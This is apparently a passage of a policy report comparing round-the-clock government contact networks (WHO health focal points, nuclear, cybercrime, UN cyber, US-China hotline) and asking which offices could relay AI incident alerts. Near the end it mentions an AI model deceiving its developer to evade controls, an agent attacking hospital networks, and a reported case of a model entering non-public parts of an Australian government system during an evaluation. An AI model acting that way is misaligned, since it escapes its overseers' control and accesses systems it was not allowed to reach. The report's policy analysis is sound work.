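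### Three reasons a report can be late

WHO's database would show the same delay whether a country detected an outbreak late, was slow to approve the notification, or chose to hold it back. Suppose outbreaks begin in three countries on 1 June and WHO hears of each on 15 June. In the first country, a rural clinic mistakes the disease for malaria and the health ministry finds out on 14 June. In the second, the health ministry knows by 4 June and the focal point drafts a notification the same day, but the finance and tourism ministries take until 15 June to approve it. In the third, the health minister reads the draft on 4 June and decides to wait until a trade fair is over.

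A government's internal records could tell them apart if they were complete, which Australia's were not, but few outsiders ever see such records.

| Reason | Closest case | Could a better contact office help? |
|---|---|---|
| The government did not know | Guinea, 2014 | A little, if the missing news was in another department |
| The office could not get clearance | No clear case above, but many focal points describe it | Yes, if the government gives it authority in advance |
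| Leaders chose silence | Wuhan, January 2020, in part | Hardly |

**The government did not know.** This caused the longest delays in the cases above, and the remedy is mostly laboratories, trained clinicians and local officials who aren't afraid to report. A contact office can only collect information that somebody in the government already has, such as a veterinary service that has found sick poultry. An AI incident contact office would face a version of this problem whenever the first people to notice an incident worked for a private company.

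**The office could not get clearance.** None of the outbreaks above shows this clearly, perhaps because public chronologies rarely record a draft waiting for approval. The evidence comes mainly from what focal points reported in surveys. Better design could reduce this delay more than the others. A government can decide in advance which messages need a signature, name a deputy for every official who signs, and let the duty officer acknowledge a verification request without asking anyone. That last change would cost nothing and disclose no information, and it could raise the 61% response rate within a year. Deciding who may send a full notification is harder, and the reform that followed COVID-19 left that largely to each state.

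Leaders chose to stay silent, and no contact office can overrule a minister. A very efficient office may only deliver an incomplete answer faster. Pressure has to come from outside, and WHO's right to ask about unofficial reports did make some difference. Two days after its first request about Wuhan, WHO had an official count of the sick, which it could send to every other government. It did not yet know that the genome was available to request, so it did not have it.

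## Who may authorise a notification, and did the 2024 reform change that?

Under the IHR, the state has the duty to notify WHO. Article 6 requires each State Party to notify "by way of the National IHR Focal Point", and under Article 4 the focal point sends urgent messages "on behalf of the State Party concerned". Neither article names the official who approves the message. A focal point can therefore be required to send notifications without having the power to decide when one should be sent.

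A state must notify WHO of any event that meets the Annex 2 criteria, so the law leaves little to decide. A reviewer can reasonably ask whether the case count is right or whether staff applied the criteria correctly, but Article 6 makes no exception for harm to tourism. However, if the focal point needs an official's signature, that official can block a notification by not signing it, without claiming a right to refuse.

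An informal consultation under Article 8 gets the same confidentiality as a notification, so a government could let the coordinator consult WHO without a senior signature and require one only for notifications. The United Kingdom requires the health ministry's approval for both.

### Who signs

The 2019 survey of focal points was anonymous, so nobody can match its figures on clearance to particular countries. Published procedures give examples from a few countries.

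| Who decides | Closest published example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The focal point alone | The UK focal point's replies to WHO about unfounded reports, apparently without prior approval | Works at 03:00 without waking anyone | A junior official takes the blame for a false alarm |
| A senior health official | PAHO's template, in which someone such as the chief medical officer signs | An expert checks the assessment | The message waits if the official and the deputy are both away |
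| Several ministries | No named country, though over a third of offices in the 2019 survey needed clearance from outside their own ministry | Agriculture or transport officials can correct mistakes | The slowest ministry sets the pace, and trade officials get a chance to object |
| The health minister or ministry | The UK health ministry's approval of notifications | The government is prepared when other countries react | Political costs enter a technical decision |

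An official at the UK ministry may sign the approval instead of the minister, so the United Kingdom is an imperfect example of political control.

Letting the focal point decide alone leaves the duty officer solely responsible. If a neighbouring country closes its border over a suspected outbreak that turns out to be a laboratory error, the officer cannot show that anyone else approved the notification. An officer worried about this may wait for another test result before notifying. Junior staff might report sooner if a chief medical officer shared the responsibility, provided that person can be reached quickly.

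PAHO's template comes close to this, since nobody formally asks the health minister for permission. But the minister is briefed before the email goes to WHO, so a minister who dislikes the news still has a chance to stop the email. A government could remove that chance by sending the email first.

Requiring several ministries to agree can catch mistakes. For example, a health official might misread a report about contaminated feed that an agriculture official would understand. But the focal point can get the same correction by asking the agriculture ministry for comments, then sending the notification at the deadline even if the ministry hasn't replied. A late correction does little damage because WHO expects updates.

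### Putting the power in writing

A government can settle the question of who signs in a statute, a decree or a standing instruction to its staff. A health ministry could fit most of it on one page. For example, an instruction might provide that:

- the duty officer acknowledges every verification request without asking anyone;
- the chief medical officer or a named deputy approves notifications;
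- if neither replies within four hours, the coordinator sends the notification;
- other ministries receive a copy when WHO does.

A minister could issue an instruction like this in a day at almost no cost, but the next minister could withdraw it just as quickly. It would normally bind only the ministry's own staff, so it could not make a nuclear regulator hand over radiation readings or stop a trade ministry from demanding to see the draft. The government needs a decree from the head of government or an act of parliament to bind other bodies in this way.

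A statute could empower the focal point to write to WHO and to demand information from other departments, and could protect its staff from punishment for honest mistakes in doing either. A law that merely names the focal point does none of these things. Legislation can also make matters worse by requiring the minister to approve every notification, because a later government would have to go back to parliament to remove that step.

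Resolve to Save Lives' *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities*, a December 2025 brief, compares similar options for the new coordinating body that the 2024 amendments require. A standalone legal or administrative instrument may be faster. Amending the public health law takes longer but lets a government deal with funding, staffing and formal authority together. The brief also suggests that a signature from the head of state or government could help when other ministries are reluctant to cooperate. These points apply equally to a focal point.

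### How the National IHR Authority came about

According to Resolve to Save Lives, the Review Committee on COVID-19 recommended that focal points have "sufficient seniority and authority" to deal with every part of government in a crisis. It also recommended that each state have a national authority responsible for carrying out the IHR as a whole.

The United States proposed a broad package of amendments in January 2022, which led to negotiations. Switzerland formally proposed a national authority that September, one of more than 300 proposals submitted. Resolve to Save Lives reports that Switzerland did not insist on a new institution, so a government could give one body both the authority's political responsibilities and the focal point's technical work.

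Negotiators dropped several stronger proposals. The United States and the European Union wanted a mechanism to examine whether states comply with the rules, which might have let other governments ask why a notification was late. Negotiators agreed instead on a committee for cooperation and mutual learning. Member states also rejected an "early action alert" for events below the level of an international health emergency.

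The World Health Assembly adopted what remained by consensus on 1 June 2024. The new body is called the National IHR Authority, and Article 4 now looks like this:

| Subject | Before the amendments | Since 19 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National bodies | A focal point, plus the authorities that carry out health measures | The same, plus a National IHR Authority, which may be the same entity as the focal point |
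| Coordinating how the state carries out the IHR | No body named | The Authority |
| The focal point's two jobs | Exchange urgent messages with WHO; collect and distribute information at home | Unchanged |
| Domestic law | Not mentioned | States must take measures to carry out the article |
| Contact details sent to WHO | The focal point's | The focal point's and the Authority's |
| Who approves a notification | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

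A new paragraph, 2 bis, requires states to take measures that include, "as appropriate, adjusting their domestic legislative and/or administrative arrangements". This is the best textual argument that the reform changed something about clearance. The paragraph covers the focal point's functions as well as the Authority's, so if a country's own rules prevent its focal point from sending an urgent message in time, other states can now cite a specific duty to change those rules. However, the government can easily reply that a change is not "appropriate", and no body can compel it to act.

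The negotiators therefore took up the Review Committee's recommendation for a national authority, but they did not add a requirement to Article 4 about the focal point's own seniority. The 24-hour deadlines did not change, and notifications still go through the focal point.

The amendments are in force for 184 of 197 states, according to Shideed and Barragán Montes in *Update from the World Health Organization*. That is two more than at first, because Palestine joined the IHR in December 2025 and Germany is no longer listed among the states that rejected the amendments. Canada is listed, so its focal point still works under the old Article 4. The United States helped initiate the amendments but also rejected them, as the US health department (HHS) announced in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were due to come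 under the new text on 19 September 2026, which would bring the total to 187 if nothing else changed.

### What an Authority is supposed to do

Article 4 gives the Authority a single task, to "coordinate the implementation of these Regulations". WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), sent to governments two months after the amendments took effect, explains the role in more detail. An Authority might advise on plans and budgets, bring ministries together and deal with WHO on policy. It might also set up procedures for working with the focal point and with "decision-makers", and these could include the rules for clearance.

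WHO assigns messages about particular health events to the focal point and leaves the rest of the correspondence to the Authority. However, the same letter lists provisions in which states may want to involve the Authority, including Articles 6 to 11, which cover notification, consultation and verification. WHO probably means the parts of these articles that give the focal point no role, but a cautious official could read the list as an invitation to send every draft notification to the Authority first.

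The contact form attached to the letter makes that prospect more worrying. WHO asks for mobile numbers at which it can reach the focal point day and night, but for the Authority it asks for ordinary mobile numbers and suggests that governments might add the office's working hours. This is reasonable for a body that reviews budgets, but it would be a serious problem if the body also had to approve urgent messages.

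WHO expects an Authority to be an institution backed by a legal or administrative instrument, with enough staff and money. It gives nine examples of where a government might put one. Two are in the office of the head of state or government, one is in the foreign ministry, and one is the secretariat of a permanent cross-sector body. The other five are in the health administration, from the minister's own office to the ministry's international relations department. Those five would be easy to set up, but they may do little to address the focal points' complaint that other ministries don't listen to the health ministry.

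### Few public signs of how states have applied it

The number of states that have named an Authority does not appear to be public. WHO puts the contact details on the restricted Event Information Site. The annual self-assessments do not yet provide the number either. Ramakrishnan reports that 191 of 197 states submitted one for 2025, but WHO kept its existing questionnaire for that round and planned a revised one for the reports due in 2027.

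The new Article 4 took effect for most states in September 2025, but governments that needed to change their laws had until 19 September 2026. Both dates have passed as of December 2026, so any state that accepted the amendments on the normal timetable and still has no Authority is late.

At least some countries in Europe must have named a National IHR Authority by July 2026. That month, WHO's European office invited both focal points and Authorities to consultations on vaccination certificates, according to the covering message that Estonia's social affairs ministry filed with WHO's letter. A WHO/Europe presentation published by IANPHI, an association of national public health institutes, also treats the two as separate networks. According to the presentation, focal points sit in public health institutes in 24 countries.

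A division into two bodies seems most likely in those 24 countries. An institute has epidemiologists and laboratories but usually little influence over a finance ministry, so a government that wants a high-ranking Authority will probably choose another body and leave the focal point, with its expertise and duty phone, at the institute.

Resolve to Save Lives accepts either one body serving as both Authority and focal point or two separate bodies. It describes the Authority as working at a "political/strategic" level and steering national policy, while the focal point works at a "technical/operational" level and needs access to surveillance data and the capacity to send WHO urgent information. The organisation warns that a new institution can disrupt existing work and leave staff unsure who does what. It recommends a gradual transition, a separate budget for coordination, and written agreements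 on sharing information. It also advises governments to use existing committees and working relationships, since these helped countries coordinate during COVID-19.

None of this advice covers who should approve a notification, so a government could follow all of it and still require the focal point to get the same approvals as before.

### Will an Authority open doors or add a signature?

The best argument for the reform is that an Authority could help the focal point get information from other agencies. If a power plant leaked radiation, a duty officer who had never spoken to the nuclear regulator would be unlikely to get the data that night, and few focal points in the 2009–2010 survey could get data on such an accident. An Authority in the prime minister's office could have introduced the focal point to the regulator a year earlier, got the regulator to sign an agreement and made sure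 that each had the other's night number. The focal point would then not need any rank of its own to get an answer.

An Authority could also reduce the number of approvals, perhaps by persuading the trade, tourism and finance ministries to receive a copy of each notification instead of voting on it. Those ministries would lose influence, so they are more likely to agree if the request comes from the prime minister's office than if it comes from an epidemiologist.

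The danger is that the Authority becomes one more office that must approve a notification. Suppose each office answers on time 90% of the time, and that the offices' delays are unrelated. If three ministries must approve, the notification leaves on time in 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases. Adding the Authority as a fourth lowers this to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the Authority instead approves on behalf of all three ministries, the share rises to 90%. Delays in real governments often coincide, for example on public holidays, so the true differences would probably be smaller.

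Office hours could delay a notification more than the extra signature would. For example, staff might finish assessing an outbreak at 18:00 on a Friday, and the chief medical officer might sign an hour later. If somebody then suggests that the Authority should see the draft because it coordinates all IHR work, the draft would wait until the Authority opens at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the assessment and 39 hours after the 24-hour deadline.

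Combining the two bodies avoids this handover. It probably suits small countries best, because a government that lists one person as its focal point will struggle to staff two institutions. The combined office would have rank and direct contact with WHO. It would also be closer to ministers, which would help it get an answer from the energy ministry but make it easier for a minister to ask for a delay. WHO recommends neither arrangement and invites governments to weigh efficiency against keeping the two functions intact.

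If the Focal Point and the Authority are separate bodies, the simplest safeguard is a written rule that the Authority receives notifications but does not approve them. The Authority would still have plenty to do before and after an outbreak. Without such a rule, the reform could easily slow reporting in countries where officials already tend to seek another opinion.

It is too early to tell which outcome is more common. The amendments were in force for only about the last fifteen weeks of 2025, so that year's poor response rate to verification requests is not evidence against them. Governments can now compare their experiences in the new committee of States Parties, which was due to meet for the first time from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference cover where states place the bodies named in Article 4 and which legal instruments empower them, according to *Draft ToR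 of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026). WHO could get more comparable answers by also asking in the revised self-assessment who must approve a notification and whether the focal point can reach that person at night.

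## Do other round-the-clock contact networks have the same weaknesses?

Other round-the-clock contact networks mostly have the same weaknesses. Police contact points for cybercrime answer test emails about as fast as health focal points do, and a newer UN network for cyber incidents seems to do worse. The network for nuclear accidents divides its work more clearly, but its response rates do not appear to be public. The military hotline between the United States and China has failed for a different reason: Chinese officials declined the call.

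### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect. The convention sets no limit in hours, and it covers only releases that may reach another country and matter for radiation safety there.

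The convention also requires continuously available contact points. In practice, states divide the work between two roles. A national warning point, reachable at all hours, receives the first message and alerts others. A competent authority, often the nuclear regulator, assesses the situation and speaks for the state. Staff at the warning point therefore do not need to understand reactors, so a police or civil defence control room that never closes can fill the role.

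The IAEA's role resembles WHO's. According to an IAEA report on a 2013 exercise, the agency receives reports from a state's competent authority and verifies unconfirmed ones. It also runs exercises at three levels of complexity. The IAEA says the simplest, ConvEx-1, tests the links to contact points that must be available day and night.

Turnout at a more complex exercise gives only a rough idea of how active the network is. The IAEA invited contact points in all of its roughly 180 member states to take part in a simulated accident at Belgium's Tihange power plant, and people from 28 countries did. The exercise focused on communicating with the public, including responding to false claims and manipulated images, so a government that skipped it might still answer a warning at night.

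The clearest known failure came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. The IAEA asked governments about possible sources, and none reported one. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. Levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so a government could argue that the convention did not require notification. Other countries did not get an explanation, even though every contact point may have worked.

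### Police requests about cybercrime

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), also known as the Budapest Convention, is a treaty on investigating computer crime. Article 35 requires each member country, or Party, to have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. If police in Tonga learn that a hacker's records are on a server in Spain, for example, their contact point can ask the Spanish one to have the data preserved before the hosting company deletes it.

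Unlike the IHR, Article 35 requires trained and equipped personnel. It calls for "immediate assistance" but sets no deadline in hours.

According to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025), 81 Parties had contact points by November 2025, and 13 of those Parties had more than one. The police hosted 68 of the contact points, prosecution services hosted 19, and cybersecurity bodies hosted only three.

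The Council of Europe tests the network with "ping" tests, short messages that ask the recipient to confirm receipt. In the test of 7 June 2023, 68 Parties eventually answered, the slowest of them after more than three days, as the Council of Europe (2023) reported. These results are very close to PAHO's email test of health focal points in December 2024:

| Time to answer the test | Police contact points, 2023 | Focal points in the Americas, 2024 |
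|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 42 of 68 (62%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| More than a day | 7 of 68 (10%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |

The two tests took place in different years and covered different countries, so the small differences between their results mean little. Nothing in the results suggests that health ministries are unusually bad at answering email. The police network did not obviously speed up afterwards. Twenty-four countries answered within 15 minutes in February 2024, the same number as eight months earlier (Council of Europe, 2024).

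A contact point that replies quickly may still be unable to do what the caller wants. Under Article 35, it carries out a request itself only if domestic law allows, and otherwise passes the request on. Preserving data is usually easier than obtaining it, which often requires a formal request for mutual legal assistance that a different authority may handle. In June 2023, the convention's committee asked for a second directory, listing those authorities. Eighteen months later, it was still asking some Parties for their details. Police contact points therefore have a problem similar to the clearance problem, but the approval they wait for usually concerns evidence in a criminal case rather than the country's reputation.

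### The UN directory for cyber incidents

The UN directory is the newest of the four networks and the only one that is both global and entirely voluntary. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 report by government experts. In 2022, states agreed to establish the directory, and it opened on 9 May 2024, when 92 of them had nominated contacts. It is meant to let governments reach each other during a serious cyber incident before a misunderstanding becomes a political crisis.

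Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. According to EU Cyber Direct, the diplomatic contact is generally in the foreign ministry and the technical contact is generally in the national computer emergency response team, which helps organisations deal with attacks on their networks.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory and sends a ping test about every six months, without announcing the exact time. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) is a transcript of a UN meeting where an official from the office described the test of 10 December 2024. Contacts had 48 hours to confirm receipt, though Dominioni gives the limit as 24 hours. Of 281 contacts, 179 (64%) answered in time, 22 answered late and 67 did not answer. The official did not account for the other 13. Nobody answered from 20 of the 112 states then registered.

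The 64% figure somewhat understates how many governments the UN could reach, because one reply per country may be enough. At least one contact replied from 92 states, or 82% of those registered. But those 92 are just under half of the UN's 193 members, since many members had not registered.

A second contact seems to have helped less than one might expect. States had registered 2.5 contacts each on average. If every state had two, and each independently failed to answer 24% of the time, neither would have answered in about 6% of states (0.24²). The actual share was 18%. Some states may have registered only one person, which would explain part of the gap. But failures also seem likely to cluster within governments, for example where nobody told either contact what the directory was for.

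The directory was only seven months old at the time, and the UN apologised for testing it so close to Christmas. The office wrote to the governments concerned and ran its first simulation in March 2025, a three-hour online exercise held only in English for lack of money.

States still have to agree on what a message should contain. According to Dominioni, the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that took over the work in 2026, still had to finish a standard template, which would be voluntary. Proposals for mandatory templates had failed because states wanted to keep control over what they share. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina told the forum in July 2026 that ping tests alone would not make the directory succeed, and that governments also need enough trust to use it in a real incident.

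### The US–China military hotline

American and Chinese defence officials have had a telephone link since 2008, but calls on it have to be arranged first. One government sends the other a request for an encrypted call or videoconference between senior officials, in a process with several steps, according to The Standard. The other government can decline at any step.

On 4 February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined to get on the line, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon's spokesman confirmed China had "declined to take that call". China maintained that the balloon was civilian and that the military should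 not be handling the matter.

An earlier failure was partly a dispute about rank. In May 2021, Pentagon officials said that Austin's office had tried three times to reach China's top military officer and got no answer, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Chinese media replied that Austin had ignored protocol by not asking for Wei, the defence minister (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). A written rule about who calls whom might have settled that argument, but in 2023 Austin asked for Wei and still did not get through.

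According to War on the Rocks, the link did work in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. War on the Rocks treats this as an exception and says China generally suspends communication during crises. The evidence comes largely from American sources, and Beijing would presumably say that it suspends contacts in response to American provocations. Either way, a caller can't rely on the line when relations are worst.

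Both governments are trying to improve it. In September 2026 they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). A working group of the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither that report nor the Chinese defence ministry's account, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), mentions a signed memorandum.

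### The five networks compared

| Network | Who may send | Who must answer | Deadline | Testing | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health focal points | The focal point, often after clearance | The focal point, for the state | 24 hours | Regional exercises and contact tests | Unanswered telephones; late replies to WHO |
| Nuclear accidents | The competent authority | The warning point first, then the competent authority | "Forthwith" | IAEA exercises at three levels | No state explained the ruthenium of 2017 |
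| Budapest Convention | Any Party's contact point | The other Party's contact point | "Immediate", with no figure | Ping tests | 7 of 68 took more than a day in 2023 |
| UN cyber directory | Any registered contact | Nobody, since it is voluntary | 48 hours, in tests only | Ping tests about twice a year; simulations | Nobody answered from 20 of 112 states in 2024 |
| US–China military link | Senior defence officials, on request | Nobody, in practice | None published | No published results | Unanswered in 2021, declined in 2023 |

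Contact details also go out of date in directories outside health. UNIDIR (2023), a study of existing directories by the UN's disarmament research institute, advised the bodies that run them to ask states regularly for updates. It found that only a few ran ping tests, which check whether a contact responds. WHO's regional offices are among the more careful managers because they do test their contacts, which is how they have found dead numbers.

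Small countries also have too few people in every field. Vanuatu told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that it must operate the UN directory, a separate 24-hour network under the new UN cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct contacts between emergency teams, "often through the same handful of officials". Australia asked governments not to overwhelm smaller states with requests. A new network might look well staffed on paper even though its contacts are the same few people already listed in other directories.

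A binding treaty probably helps, but we can't tell how much from these figures. About 90% of the police contact points that answered did so within a day, compared with 64% of the UN's contacts within two. The first figure counts countries and leaves out any that never replied, while the second counts individuals. The police network is also twenty years older, and its members use it for real cases. An officer who handles foreign requests every week has more reason to check the mailbox than a diplomat waiting for a rare cyber crisis.

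The networks differ most in how much a government can lose by answering. A police force that preserves a foreign hacker's data gives away little and may need the same favour next month. A government that reports its own outbreak or radiation leak may lose trade. The military link is more political still, because a government can refuse a call to show anger. Clearer procedures can help a police network a lot, but they help much less when governments sometimes don't want to answer.

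### Could cyber contact points carry AI alerts?

Existing contact networks could handle some AI incidents without a new office or telephone number. If thieves copy a leading model's weights to a server abroad, the police can ask their foreign counterparts to preserve the server's records, as they would after a bank fraud. If an AI agent breaks into hospital networks in six countries, the technical contacts in the UN directory already know how to trace an intrusion and warn other hospitals. They can start before anyone has established whether a person or an AI system is behind the attack.

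Reuse would also save a lot of time. The UN directory began working eleven years after it was mentioned in a report, and a separate one for AI could easily take as long. Existing contacts may already know each other. Tonga told the Global Mechanism that when attackers hit its health system in 2025, it got help quickly because of its established relationships with partners.

The case for reuse is weaker when an incident involves neither a crime nor a break-in. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has released in forty countries will help users make a dangerous pathogen despite its safeguards. Article 35 covers criminal investigations, so the police contact point might have no case to open. A computer emergency team would have no intrusion to trace, and its staff might not know whom to call in the health ministry. Focal points had similar trouble in the radiological exercise, when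 most notified WHO but few could describe the accident.

The police network also has a coverage problem. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, so the network couldn't carry alerts between the United States and China, the two countries where most leading AI developers are based. The UN directory is open to both, but its test allows 48 hours for a reply, which is poor preparation for an attack that spreads within an hour.

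States may also resist giving the directory more to do. Mexico and South Korea have suggested that confidence-building measures could help with AI risks. But Dominioni found that governments preferred to implement existing measures before adding new ones, and that some objected to adding real-time information sharing. They were also wary of proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts. Such contacts matter more for AI than for most cyber incidents, because a frontier developer may be the only organisation able to say what its model did or switch it off. A computer emergency team that receives a foreign alert at night would need a way to reach the developer and, in some cases, the legal power to demand an answer.

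A sensible compromise would be to divide the work as the nuclear network does. Existing cyber contacts could serve as the warning point for AI, where they would receive the first message and alert the right people, while a separate authority assesses the incident and speaks for the government. In a country without frontier developers, that authority might be two or three named officials with other jobs. A country that hosts such developers needs more than that, because foreign governments will ask it questions that only the developer can answer. Callers could still reach its specialists through the cyber team's existing number.

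The UN could test this cheaply by using an AI incident as the scenario for its next simulation. The simulation would be useful if it measured how many of the cyber contacts can find someone in their own government who understands the model involved, and how long that takes.

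## Which offices could send or receive AI alerts today?

A few public offices already receive incident reports from AI companies, but none does a focal point's job. The European Union and California require some reports, mostly within days or weeks, and have few provisions for warning other countries. The United States and China have agreed to alert each other directly, but by the second half of November 2026 neither had announced who would staff the channel or what would trigger an alert.

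### The European Union has contact points, mainly for regulators

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest on paper to copying the focal point. Article 70 requires each of the 27 member states to name a single point of contact from the authorities that supervise AI products on its market, and to publish electronic contact details for it. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and many governments missed it. States designated their IHR focal points faster, with 183 doing so within five months of the IHR taking effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because a government could give the focal point role to an existing office by letter, while many EU states needed a new law to appoint their AI authorities.

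A single point of contact under the Act resembles a focal point mostly in name. It helps the public, companies and other EU authorities find the right national regulator. The Act doesn't require anyone to answer at night and sets no 24-hour limit for replying to another government.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. That authority must immediately notify the European Commission. But EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, most of them to December 2027, so Article 73 will apply to few systems until then.

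Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for a cross-border emergency, have a separate reporting duty. Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

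| What happened | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

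These are maximum periods, counted from the day the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement. Companies should report sooner if they can, and a first report may be incomplete.

The five-day deadline is the most useful part of the code for other countries, because a developer has to report stolen weights even if no one has used them to cause harm. Under Article 73, a theft becomes reportable only once it has led to one of the harms the Act lists. But five days is long enough for thieves to copy the weights to other countries. A developer that discovers a theft at noon on a Monday could tell the AI Office on Saturday morning and still be on time.

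Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. By contrast, the IHR give focal points no explicit power to demand information, even from other ministries.

It has less freedom to share what it learns. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only where they have an arrangement that protects it. Officials could presumably still call their counterparts in Canberra or Tokyo with a general warning. But the details a foreign security team would want, such as how the thieves got in, are the most likely to be confidential, so the EU would need to negotiate these arrangements before an emergency.

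### In the United States, the states collect the reports

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

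The definition leaves out some events that foreign governments would want to know about. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not require injury when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report the deception to California if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

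California's Office of Emergency Services already runs a warning centre around the clock for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and its staff could take calls about AI at almost no extra cost. However, SB 53 gives the office little power to act on them. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law sets no deadline and doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to one million dollars for a violation, but the emergency office has no explicit power to make a developer answer follow-up questions.

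New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's ordinary one. But the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that is still investigating is not yet late. Article 6 of the IHR has the same weakness.

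Neither state can speak for the United States, because the federal government is responsible for foreign relations. The nearest federal equivalent to a technical authority is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. Its staff would understand an alert about a dangerous model better than most officials would. But CAISI works with developers mainly through voluntary agreements, and no general federal law requires companies to report AI incidents to it.

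Another candidate is the task force President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's position has some advantages, since intelligence agencies work through the night and have direct access to the president. But a Chinese official would probably hesitate to describe a security failure to an American intelligence chief, and some companies might too. The government has not publicly given the task force any role in answering foreign alerts.

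### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has one of the strongest technical teams in any government. It tests models before and after release and works with counterparts abroad. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation and was not set up as an emergency service. If an AI agent attacked British hospitals at night, the National Cyber Security Centre, which handles serious attacks on networks, would be more likely to respond first. Its officials could call the institute for advice.

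China has the shortest deadlines, although its rules cover cybersecurity in general, not specifically AI. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, network operators must report a fairly serious incident within four hours to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, or to its provincial branch. Operators of critical infrastructure must report to the authorities responsible for them within one hour. The CAC accepts reports through a national hotline, 12387. It also supervises public generative AI services, whose providers must cooperate with its inspections and explain, for example, where their training data came from.

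The Chinese government could therefore learn of a theft of weights from a Chinese developer the same afternoon, provided the company classed it as serious enough. It is less clear whether other countries would be told, because the four-hour rule only covers informing the Chinese state. China's reply to WHO in January 2020 shows that the government may know much more than its contact office sends.

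| Office | Open at all hours? | May it contact a foreign government? | Can it compel answers from developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU single points of contact | The AI Act does not require it | Yes, but confidential details need a protective arrangement | Yes, as market regulators |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act does not require it | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Its general warning centre is | Not among the recipients that SB 53 lists | It receives compulsory reports but has no explicit power to question |
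| New York's new office | The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect | Foreign relations are a federal matter | Reports become compulsory in 2027 |
| CAISI | Not set up as an emergency service | Yes, for technical cooperation | No general power |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not set up as an emergency service | Yes, for technical cooperation | No general power |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Its short deadlines imply night cover | Yes, though the foreign ministry would probably be involved | Yes |

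No office in the table clearly has all three. The CAC comes closest, but foreign governments have no right to an answer from it. The EU and the United States could fill the gaps with existing offices by having a night desk take the call and giving it the telephone numbers of people who can question a developer.

### An American model in an Australian government system

A recent incident illustrates these gaps. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

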